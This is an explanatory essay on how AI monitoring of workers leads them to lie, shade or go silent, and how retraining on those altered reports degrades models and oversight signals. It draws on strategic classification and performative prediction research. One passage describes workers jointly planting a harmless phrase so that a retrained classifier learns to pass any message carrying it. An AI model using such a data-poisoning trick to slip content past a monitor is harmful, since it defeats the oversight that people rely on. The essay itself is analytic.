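# How AI Monitoring Can Make People Less Honest and Corrupt the Data AI Learns From

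## How AI systems learn from the people they watch

AI monitoring is the use of an AI system to watch, score, grade or flag people. Engineers also train many AI systems on records of what people wrote, did and rated, and update them as new records come in. When the people being monitored also supply these records, monitoring can change the data. Someone who expects a message to count against them may write a different message, or none at all, and the next model then learns from a record that the previous model influenced. The research field of performative prediction studies the general case, in which using a model changes the data that later models learn from.

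The discussion below uses an invented example. An insurance company installs an AI system that reads staff messages and gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. A high score means the message may point to fraud, a legal problem or a leak. A claims handler writes to a colleague that the company overpaid a garage on six repairs and that somebody probably knew. The message scores 91, and her manager asks her to explain it in a meeting. The meeting is friendly enough, but other handlers hear about it, and over the following months they start writing "can you ring me about the garage file?" instead of putting such concerns in writing. After a year, the software supplier updates the system using that year's messages, many of them guarded, and the company uses the new version to monitor the same handlers.

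The example contains a loop with four links:

1. A system monitors people.
2. People change their reports. A report, in this sense, is anything a person says or does that a system records as data: an answer, a rating, a complaint, a work log.
3. The changed reports become training data, or they become oversight signals, meaning human reports, ratings or complaints that somebody uses to judge or correct an AI system.
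4. The new system goes to work on the same people, who may adjust again.

A firm can have some of these links without the others. Co-op Legal Services in Britain uses AI built on OpenAI's technology to grade staff calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). This monitoring is close to what the invented insurer does, but grading calls does not by itself add them to a new model's training data.

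In April 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook, told US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots to train AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported. A spokesperson said the purpose was only AI training, not surveillance or performance reviews, according to Heise's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta suspended it after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) adds that Meta has not explained whether it ever trained a model on the data, so the case shows only that Meta collected data for that purpose.

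Twenty-six Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity from keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, and used the scores to choose whom to lay off. A federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case, according to *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), an article in the trade publication Human Resources Director. The allegation remains unproven and may concern different systems from the ones the spokesperson described, but an employee deciding what to type would have trouble telling the systems apart.

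### How common monitoring is

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one software tool for monitoring workers, compared with an average of 67% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 32% in Japan. These figures include a lot of mundane software, such as tools that track working time, and the OECD warns that the tools are not necessarily AI.

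The survey item closest to the invented insurer's case is software that monitors the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails. The gap between countries is much wider for this item. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that the same survey found such software in 55% of firms in the United States, 8% in Japan and 6% in the European countries.

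*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's research centre, analyses a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU states from late 2024 and early 2025. Among EU workers, 37% said that their employer digitally monitored their working hours, 12% their calls or emails, and 11% their computer use. In the four European countries that the OECD also covered, the share for calls or emails was 11% or 12%, about double the OECD's figure. The questions differ, though, since an employer can monitor calls by logging who phoned whom without analysing what they said. The OECD also counted firms rather than workers.

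In a July 2024 survey of 1,273 US workers, 68% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024). About 18% thought their organisation used such technology to discourage workers from discussing problems at work.

Workers can only report the monitoring they know about, and in the European survey only about half said that their employer had told them explicitly. Equitable Growth notes that some workers also assume monitoring exists where it doesn't. Both errors make it harder to measure how much monitoring goes on, but they matter less for the feedback loop, because people adjust to the monitoring they believe in. A handler who has never heard of the risk score has no reason to write differently, while Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, describes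 keeping workplace chat messages "dry to the point of dullness" with no evidence that anybody reads them.

It is much less clear how often employers train AI on the data they collect. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) note in *Labor as Capital*, an economics working paper, that neither the OECD survey nor the American one mentions that use. Using the OECD data, they report that 75% of US firms collect data on workers through monitoring tools, and that 90% of those firms give workers no way to opt out. Many US firms therefore already collect data that they could use to train AI.

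### Training data, labels and retraining

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, while an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Training means adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples, which are called the training data. Each example often has a label, the answer the model should give. At the insurer, each example is a message, and its label records whether the compliance department later confirmed a problem.

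Labels can come from people's judgements, from later events, or from records that a firm keeps anyway. Cullen and colleagues describe customer-service models that developers train on call transcripts. The labels may include the length of the call and whether the speaker was one of the firm's recognised top performers, so that the model learns how top performers handle customers. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning, which means taking a general model that already handles language well and training it further on one company's material.

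A guarded message can damage either the label or the text of a training example. For instance, "can you ring me about the garage file?" might conceal a serious suspicion. If nobody investigates, the message enters the training data labelled "no problem", and the model learns to treat such messages as harmless. If somebody investigates and finds the overpayment, the label is correct, but the text doesn't mention money or garages overcharging, so the model can learn from it only that a request for a phone call is a warning sign. The next version flags these requests, including innocent ones, and the handlers learn to avoid them too.

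Retraining means fitting a model again on data gathered while its predecessor was in use. Firms retrain because products change, fraudsters change their methods, and a model trained on old messages gradually becomes less accurate. But standard methods assume that the data come from a fixed source that the model does not affect. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on performative prediction, describes how that assumption fails when people act on a model's outputs, or react to them, and the results become training data. Whether the model then stabilizes or drifts under repeated retraining is a mathematical question with its own literature.

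### Ratings from users and RLHF

Chatbots also learn from their users. When a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, or picks the better of two answers, the developer can use that choice in training. Developers may also train on the conversation itself. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the May 2025 privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some offered no way to do so.

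The best-known method for learning from ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) describes the basic procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. The language model then produces many answers, the reward model rates them, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high ratings. Because people judge only a limited sample of answers and the reward model rates the rest, an error in the sample can affect the ratings of many other answers.

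RLHF is only one of the methods developers now use to finish training a model. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the form of a helpful reply, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A dishonest rating doesn't change whether a mathematical answer is correct. Ratings matter most for style and for preferences that are hard to put into a formula, where there is no answer key to check the raters against.

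### Monitoring people and overseeing AI

Human oversight of AI is the reverse of AI monitoring, because people judge the system and can correct or stop it. A recent California law covers both. According to *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026), SB 947 bars employers from letting AI discipline or fire staff without human oversight. Employers may still use AI to monitor workers, but a person has to check the AI's conclusions before anyone loses a job because of them.

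The same person can be monitored by an AI system and also provide feedback used to correct it. Suppose the insurer lets the handler mark each alert as fair or unfair. The system monitors her messages, and her ratings are an oversight signal that the supplier uses to find the system's errors. If she suspects that her manager sees the ratings, she may mark an alert as fair even though she thinks it's absurd, and the supplier will then count a mistake as a success.

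Real firms have arrangements that invite this. Nearly 90% of the managers in the OECD survey said their firm had at least one safeguard around its management software, such as audits, complaint channels or consultation of workers. Almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives, though TUAC objects that the consultations mostly reached managers. Either way, the people best placed to report that the software scores them wrongly also depend on those scores for their standing.

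An employer can also collect messages without meaning to judge anyone. Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, told Human Resources Director that "listening" differs from monitoring because the employer discloses it, looks only at aggregate themes and punishes nobody. Granger considers workplace chat a rich source of data on how people really feel, provided employers keep to those terms. That condition matters because people are candid in chat while they expect no consequences. Employees, however, have to take their employer's word for whether it is listening or monitoring.

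### Four responses that look alike in the data

Suppose that 40 in every 1,000 messages mentioned a payment error before the insurer installed its system, and only 10 do a year later. The drop could have at least four explanations, though management would like to conclude that errors have fallen.

The handlers may be lying, as when one of them believes that the garage overcharged but writes that the invoices are in order. They may be shading, which means softening a report or choosing its emphasis so that it conveys less than the writer believes. For example, a handler who is sure the company lost money might write that "a couple of items could merit a second look". Lies and shaded reports are both misreports, meaning reports that differ from what the person believes, or from what they would have done unobserved, because of the consequences they expect. The handlers may also have gone silent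 and never written the message that would have mentioned the error. Or they may now check invoices before paying them, so that there are fewer errors to mention.

Only some of this is dishonest. The handler who checks her invoices, for example, has deceived nobody. People are dishonest when they try to get others to believe something they don't believe themselves, as the liar plainly does. Shading is dishonest when the writer picks words so that the reader will underestimate the problem, though a colleague who knows the office code may read "a second look" exactly as the writer meant it. Silence is harder to judge. Few people owe their employer a written record of every suspicion, and keeping one's thoughts out of a permanent log can be ordinary prudence or a wish for privacy. Silence becomes deceptive when the person has a duty to report, or has been asked directly, and knows that others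 will take it to mean that all is well.

Still, her conduct is limited as evidence. If she checks carefully only on the accounts she believes the system covers, the log is accurate for those accounts but misleading about the rest. A real change in conduct may also be a change for the worse. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. If she had complied, the records would have correctly shown shorter appointments, but her patients might have been worse off.

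Honest improvement can mislead a retrained model too. Fybish and Susnjak use the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon need to return. A patient who knows that a "high-risk" rating brings extra care may exaggerate symptoms to get it. Another patient reports symptoms honestly, gets the rating and the extra care, and stays well. The record now pairs a high-risk patient with a good outcome. If engineers retrain on that record and leave out the extra care, the new model will rate similar patients as being at lower risk than they are.

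The insurer could settle part of the question by auditing the payments. If the garage is still overcharging, the 30 missing messages do not reflect better work. Even then, management would not know whether the handlers had lied, softened their words or stopped writing.

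## Why a person who is scored changes what they report

A person who lies, softens a message or stays silent may be weighing the benefits of a better score against what it would take to get one. Strategic classification is the study of this calculation and of how an institution should respond if it knows that people are making it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard model. It opens with the example of a school that learns that pupils with many books at home tend to do well. If the school starts to use the number of books in its admissions decisions, parents can buy books that nobody will read, and the number soon becomes a poor predictor of how well a pupil will do.

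### The best-response model

The model is a game with two moves. The institution publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features, meaning the facts about them that it can see. Each person then decides whether to change those features. Hardt and colleagues assume that people do whatever pays best, and write this "best response" as:

Δ(x) = argmax_y { f(y) − c(x, y) }

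Here x is the person's original features, and y is any set of features they could present instead. The rule f gives f(y) = 1 if it accepts y and f(y) = −1 if it rejects y. The cost of changing from x to y is c(x, y). The term "argmax_y" means the y that maximizes the expression in braces, so Δ(x) is what the person presents.

Going from rejection to acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. People therefore change their features only if they can get accepted at a cost below 2. Those whose lowest cost is exactly 2 change nothing, and neither do those the rule already accepts.

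The institution chooses its rule first, anticipating how people will respond. It wants its decision on the features a person presents, f(Δ(x)), to match the correct decision on their original features. Hardt and colleagues show that it can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when each set of features has its own price and changing from one to another costs the difference, as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For arbitrary costs, they show that the problem is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

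At the invented insurer, the handler wants a low score, so "acceptance" means staying below the level that triggers an alert. Her x is the message she would write if nobody scored it, and her y is the message she sends. The drawbacks of changing it include the time it takes, the risk that her colleague misses the point, and any discomfort at being less than frank. A phone call takes her a few minutes. If the model is right, even a mild dislike of meetings with her manager is enough to change what she puts in writing.

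### What happens when the institution raises the threshold

Suppose people's true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those at 5 or more are qualified. The institution sees only the values people report. A person gains 2 by passing and loses 1 for each point they exaggerate.

With the threshold at 5, a person whose true value is 4 loses 1 by reporting a 5 but gains 2 from being accepted. Everyone else above 3 and below 5 also reports a 5. A person at 3 would lose 2 to gain 2, and so reports the true value. As a result, the institution accepts a fifth of the population by mistake.

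It can keep unqualified people out by raising the threshold to 7. Exaggerating that much is then not worthwhile for anyone below 5. But qualified people between 5 and 7, who had no reason to lie before, now fall short if they tell the truth, so they report a 7.

| Threshold | Who exaggerates | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people who exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Those between 3 and 5 | 20% of everyone | None |
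| 6 | Those between 4 and 6 | 10% of everyone | 10% of everyone |
| 7 | Those between 5 and 7 | None | 20% of everyone |

Raising the threshold makes the institution's decisions more accurate, but the same number of people exaggerate in every row, so the reports are as false as before. At a threshold of 7, the records show many people at exactly 7 and almost nobody between 5 and 7, where a fifth of the population really is. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that when bank customers change their finances to suit a lending model, the correlations it learned from earlier customers stop holding, which matters once somebody retrains the model.

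In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove that the trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that qualified people must bear to pass. In the example, it rises from 0 at a threshold of 5 to 0.1 at 6 and 0.4 at 7. Any threshold that makes the institution more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also raises the social burden. The burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap widens as the institution protects itself better. They note that creditworthy Americans already open credit lines just to improve their scores, and suggest that institutions should often settle for a threshold between the two extremes.

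### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge every decision against people's original features, so they treat any change a person makes as a problem for the institution. This leaves out real improvement, as when the handler starts checking her invoices. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish gaming, which raises a score without raising the quality it is meant to measure, from improvement, which raises both. In their model, people choose between the two according to how much each adds to the score for a given amount of effort.

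Their example is a student whose grade combines a test and homework. Studying helps with both, cheating helps only with the test, and copying answers helps only with the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. Cheating or copying raises a single mark faster, but matching an hour of study on both marks would take 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in all. A teacher who weights the two marks properly can therefore make studying the best use of the student's time.

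The result depends on the numbers. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would replace an hour of study, and the student would never study under any grading scheme that rewards higher marks. The insurer's system is vulnerable in this way because it scores only one thing. Wording a message blandly is much easier than running a department without payment errors, and it raises the score just as much. If the company also counted the results of payment audits, bland wording would improve only one of the two measures.

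Improvement becomes more attractive when its benefits last. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models people who face a series of thresholds, and shows that they never choose to improve if

(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻

where c⁺ is the cost of a unit of improvement, c⁻ is the cost of a unit of gaming, and β and γ are numbers below 1 that represent people's foresight and how well they retain what they have gained. If improving costs 3 and gaming costs 2, a one-off test can never induce improvement. If βγ is 0.5, the long-run cost of improving falls to 1.5, and a well-designed series of tests may succeed.

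The choice also depends on how far a person is from the threshold. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), improvement is certain to work but takes more effort than manipulation, which may fail. People just short of the threshold prefer manipulation, while people further away choose improvement if it takes little enough effort.

Some responses to being scored are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a case from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, involving a child-welfare risk tool whose inputs include a family's use of public services such as food stamps. Eubanks argues that families may then avoid help they need for fear of looking high-risk.

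### When people have to guess the rule

The insurer's staff don't know how the system computes its scores. Institutions often keep such rules secret to prevent gaming, but Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy would hold, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people try to work out a hidden rule. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error an institution makes by hiding a rule that it designed to withstand gaming by people who know it.

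The researchers simulated applicants' responses on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. Hiding the lending rule raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. With few decisions to learn from, roughly half of the qualified applicants were rejected but would have been approved under a public rule. One simulated applicant would have got a loan if she had left her figures alone. But the lender had turned down nearly everyone she knew, so she changed her figures and was rejected.

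Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who respond to past rules, as students do when universities publish last year's cutoffs. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the institution's mistakes by a factor that can grow with how far back people remember.

Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which the price of opacity was negative, meaning that the institution made fewer errors by keeping its rule secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that an institution can gain accuracy by revealing part of its rule, if that part helps qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to pass too. But people who see only an explanation of the model may misread how it works and act against their own interests, according to *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025).

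Staff who have to guess how messages are scored can also leave out more than the scoring gives them reason to. The other handlers know only that a message about a garage led to a meeting. They may stop mentioning garages, money, or doubts of any kind, even in messages that would have scored 5. Even people who know the rule don't always calculate well. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that real manipulation differs substantially from best response, so the formula is better for predicting the direction in which people will change their reports than for predicting who will change them and by how much.

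### Leaving things out

Leaving out a report is often easier than making up a false one. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) studies people who can hide unfavourable features, such as bad test scores. The choice of classification rule then determines which data go missing. The paper offers training methods that remove the incentive to hide features, an approach related to the strategyproof rules discussed later.

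*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) shows how the treatment of missing items affects what people disclose. In its model, a receiver averages the items that senders choose to show and ignores the ones they leave blank. A sender who wants a high average gains by hiding every item that would lower it. If the receiver pays more attention to this sender, the average rises, and the sender then shows fewer and more extreme items. This effect weakens if the receiver fills each known blank with a fixed benchmark value, and it disappears as the weight given to each blank approaches that of a real item. Even then, the sender hides whatever falls below the benchmark.

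The insurer can't use that remedy. An empty field on a form is visible, but the insurer doesn't know how many messages its handlers decided not to write.

### When some people can exaggerate more cheaply

In the threshold example, each extra point is equally hard for everyone to gain. Qian and Yu (2026) drop this assumption in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*. They study an employer who can see applicants' credentials and work history, but has to infer their other qualities from reports that applicants can inflate, such as cover letters and take-home assignments. Generative AI makes these reports easier to inflate, and some applicants are better than others at using it to do so.

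With the same threshold of 5, an applicant who has a true value of 2 and pays 0.5 for each point added to their report can pass at a cost of 1.5. An applicant who has a true value of 4 but pays 4 per point would have to spend 4 to gain 2, and so fails, while the weaker applicant gets in. The more applicants differ in what they pay per point, the more a high report reflects skill at producing reports.

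Qian and Yu prove that the benefit of using reports then shrinks towards zero under any screening rule, and that the best policy for society approaches selection on credentials and history alone. They call this "strategic feature collapse". Until that point reports keep some value, and the employer can capture most of it by admitting people with strong credentials without a report and letting some of the others try to qualify with one. An employer that ignores the effort reports take may keep demanding them after they stop affecting whom it hires, and applicants can put nearly as much effort into them as the job is worth to them.

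The proof assumes that, among people with the same credentials, skill at inflating reports is unrelated to the qualities the employer wants. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers and applicants most, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

### Responding as a group

One handler can change her own messages, but she has little influence over what a model learns from everyone's. A group may have much more influence. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes algorithmic collective action as coordinated behaviour by users who want to steer a model towards a shared goal. They may alter their data together, or withhold it in a "data strike".

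*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses groups that plant a pattern in their data so that a classifier learns to connect it with a label they have chosen. Their success depends on how large the groups are and how well their aims agree. The handlers could, for instance, all add the same harmless phrase to their routine messages. If the supplier then trained a new model on these messages, the model might learn to connect the phrase with "no problem", and any handler could add it to a message that did matter to hide that message from the model.

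Such a plan is hard to organise because each participant bears the burden of altering their own data, while people who did nothing share the benefit. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, add that altering data can be risky for members, so a group needs to estimate the likely effect before acting. Handlers who each privately decide to pick up the phone avoid both difficulties, so uncoordinated silence seems the more likely problem at most firms.

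### The case for detection and punishment

Institutions can also check what people report and punish those who misreport, and people who expect this may tell the truth. Economists have studied this idea for decades. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) cites Townsend's 1979 work on lenders who pay to verify what a borrower earned, and Border and Sobel's 1987 work on audits that deter people from under-reporting their wealth. On this view, monitoring should make people more honest, and an institution that raises its threshold is harming qualified people when it could hire a few inspectors instead.

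Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the standard model. Write p for the probability of catching a fake, S for the stakes (the difference between being accepted and being caught) and D for what a person saves by faking instead of taking the honest route. The institution deters faking when

p × S ≥ D

In their example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or inflate a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if caught faking. If the lender catches 5% of fakes, faking costs 0.2 plus an expected 0.1, so the applicant fakes. If it catches 40%, faking costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant's choice switches at 20%. The same scoring rule can therefore lead identical people to game it at one institution and improve at another.

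Audits can also prevent exaggeration in the threshold example. The threshold stays at 5, and anyone caught exaggerating loses the pass, worth 2, and pays a fine of 2, for a total loss of 4. People just below 5 gain the most from exaggerating, almost 2. If the institution catches half of all false reports, the expected loss is 2, so nobody exaggerates, and qualified people can pass by reporting their true values. If it catches only a quarter, the expected loss is 1. People between 3 and 4 then stop exaggerating, but those between 4 and 5 continue.

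An institution does not need to check everybody to discourage lying. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) imagine a home exam for which students report their own marks and a teacher can retest some of them. Under one version of their rule, anyone who reports 50% or less receives 50% unchecked. The teacher retests 37.5% of those who report 80% and half of those who report 100%, and gives zero to anyone caught lying. A weak student who claims 80% therefore has a 62.5% chance of getting it and otherwise gets zero. That averages 50%, which the student would have received anyway by being honest. The rule is lenient towards the weakest students, because they receive 50% even if their true mark is lower. A lower minimum mark would reduce the leniency but require more retests. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can improve on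 both leniency and the number of retests if it makes honesty the best policy, never punishes honest students and keeps the same maximum penalty. The proof assumes that a retest reveals a student's true ability.

Conscience can also help. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could gain by misreporting their type to the person who designed the rules. They reported more truthfully when the wording made a misreport an explicit lie. In the standard model's notation, the wording raised c.

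### When monitoring makes reports more truthful

In theory, monitoring improves reports if the probability of detection multiplied by the stakes is at least as large as what people gain by misreporting. However, monitoring can raise both sides of this inequality. It may catch more false reports, but it also attaches consequences to true ones, which gives people a new reason not to report truthfully.

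When the handler claims travel expenses, an accurate claim does her no harm, and the company can check it against receipts. An AI system that does the checking makes a false claim more likely to be caught without making honesty more burdensome, so her claims should become more accurate. Her suspicion about the garage is different, because a frank message means a meeting and nobody can check how suspicious she really was. If the meeting is a burden of 2 units and a phone call is a burden of 0.5, she gains 1.5 units by calling instead of writing. Even a penalty of 20 units would deter her only if the company had at least a 7.5% chance of finding out what she had kept out of writing.

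Penalties for false statements may also push people into silence. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when the honest route is a greater burden than acceptance is worth, people who can no longer fake drop out. A handler who fears both being frank and being caught in a lie can choose to write nothing.

Audits also produce false accusations. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, more intense auditing raises social welfare until it is just enough to deter gaming, then lowers it. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, because deterrence depends only on the severity of the penalty multiplied by the number of checks. A planner who counts that harm prefers more checks and milder penalties.

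False accusations also weaken deterrence. The threat of punishment deters lying only to the extent that a false report is more likely to be punished than a true one, so when honest reports are sometimes punished, people have less to gain by being honest. At the insurer, being frank is riskier than being evasive. The frank message about the garage led to a meeting, while the handlers who asked for a phone call heard nothing.

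## What happens when a model is retrained on changed reports

The insurer's supplier trains each new model on a year of messages that the previous one influenced. The theory of performative prediction covers whether this cycle settles down and, if so, where. It treats people's reactions as an input, so whether a handler lied, softened her words or made a phone call matters only through its effect on the data.

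The theory describes these reactions with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data, meaning how often each kind of record appears, while that model is in use. If the data source is fixed, as is usually assumed, D(θ) is the same for every θ. In the basic version of the map, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the data depend only on the current model, so people react to each model as if it were the first they had met. Real handlers remember the meeting about the garage, and may be as wary of a milder new model as they were of the old one.

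### A model that drifts from 10 to 7

In this invented example, the insurer's AI system estimates how many errors a team makes per 1,000 payments, and the supplier retrains it every month on the team's own reports. The staff know the true figure is 10 but are willing to admit to only 7. The report form is pre-filled with the model's latest estimate, and the staff move that number a fifth of the way towards 7 before they submit it. Each report is therefore a weighted average, with 20% of the weight on 7 and 80% on the model's estimate.

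If the model starts at the correct value, the first reports are 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.4. The retrained model outputs 9.4, so the next reports are 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 9.4 = 8.92, and so on.

| Retrainings so far | Model's output | Reports it receives | Gap between model and reports | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.40 | 8.92 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 8.92 | 8.54 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
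| 3 | 8.54 | 8.23 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 7.32 | 7.26 | 0.06 | 2.68 |
| In the long run | 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The model gets worse every month, but a supplier who tests it against the reports will see it improve every month. The supplier can't detect the decline from its data because nobody ever records a 10.

The final error would be the same if the form were blank. Staff would report 7 at once, and the model would reach 7 after a single retraining. Showing them the model's estimate only makes the decline gradual, and so harder to notice. A model that started at 4 would also eventually reach 7.

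### When retraining converges

Researchers call this monthly routine repeated risk minimization. A loss, written ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model fits a record z, and the risk is the average loss. Each new model minimizes the risk on the data that its predecessor brought about:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θₜ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

The letter E stands for an average, and z∼D(θₜ) means that the records come from people who are living with model number t.

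Perdomo and co-authors founded the field in 2020 with a proof that the routine converges if people's reactions are weak enough. The condition, which Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) restate in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, can be written as

ε < γ/s

where ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most they can shift when the model changes by one unit. The number s limits how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss. The number γ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A sharply curved loss holds the best-fitting model in place, so a shift of one unit in the data moves that model by at most s/γ. A change of one unit in this month's model can therefore change next month's by at most εs/γ. If that product is below 1, the changes shrink each month by at least a fixed proportion, and the models converge.

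In the example, the loss is the squared difference between output and report, which makes s/γ equal to 1. The sensitivity is 0.8, because the reports move by 0.8 when the model's output moves by 1. Each monthly change is therefore 0.8 times the previous one, going from 0.6 to 0.48 to 0.38. If the staff always reported one less than the number on the form, the sensitivity would be 1, and the model's output would fall by 1 every month without settling.

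### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brings about leaves it unchanged:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is the average loss of a model on its own data:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

Testing whether a model is stable means holding the data fixed and checking whether another model would fit them better, while testing whether it is optimal means letting the data change with each candidate model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is therefore much easier to check. An engineer needs only one model and the data it produced, whereas proving that a model is optimal requires working out how people would have reacted to all the others.

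Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear their own ideas repeated and learn nothing about whether those ideas make sense elsewhere. They prove that a stable model can be the worst one available. In a version of their construction with convenient numbers, the model is a number θ between −10 and 10, the data it brings about all equal 0.8θ, and the loss on a data point z is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining turns any θ into 0.8θ, so a model that starts at 10 goes to 8, then 6.4, and eventually approaches 0. But the performative risk is −0.3θ², which rises from −30 at the start toward 0. Lower risk is better, so each round of retraining makes the model worse.

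Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a predictor's forecasts can perfectly match the outcomes they cause and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes. Suppose the interest rate a lender sets for each borrower produces exactly the default rate the lender predicted. If it predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone, half of its borrowers default, and its forecasts look perfectly calibrated even though they don't distinguish one borrower from another. If it had predicted 0% for everyone, nobody would have defaulted, and it would have been right every time. Perdomo remarks that someone who saw only the resulting data might think the predictor was very good and had no influence on the outcomes.

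Miller and colleagues conclude that institutions should look for the optimal model instead of retraining until nothing changes. Finding the optimal model would not help the insurer. In the error-rate example, a model that outputs θ receives reports of 1.4 + 0.8θ, so its performative risk is (0.2θ − 1.4)². The risk is zero at θ = 7, so the stable model is also the optimal one. A model that outputs the true value of 10 has a higher risk because it receives reports of 9.4. Stability and optimality are both measured against the records people produce, not against what those people believe.

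### Runaway feedback and the stable-signal theorem

The 2020 condition guarantees convergence only when people react weakly. For stronger reactions, many researchers have worried mainly about self-fulfilling predictions. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital model that predicts which patients are likely to die. Doctors may respond to a high prediction by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient then dies, and the death is recorded as a correct prediction. Similar loops can arise when police send patrols wherever a model predicts crime and then record more crime there. On this view, retraining amplifies the first model's errors.

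Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining tends to do something else. Hardt assumes that the average recorded outcome has the form

αf* + βh

where h is the prediction of the model in use and f* is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. The numbers α and β are the strengths of the signal and of the feedback. One of Hardt's illustrations is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The stable signal might be a video's quality, while the prediction adds to the watch time because the platform displays promising videos more prominently.

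If the loss is the squared error, the model that best fits the new data predicts their average, so each retraining replaces the prediction f with αf* + βf. The only value that this leaves unchanged is

αf*/(1 − β)

and the distance to it is multiplied by β each time. Retraining therefore converges exactly when β lies between −1 and 1, unless the model started at the stable point. A negative β describes self-negating predictions, such as traffic forecasts that lead drivers to avoid a busy road. Suppose the delay on a road is 10 minutes minus half the forecast delay. Forecasts that start at 10 go to 5, 7.5 and 6.25, overshooting less each time, and settle at 6.67.

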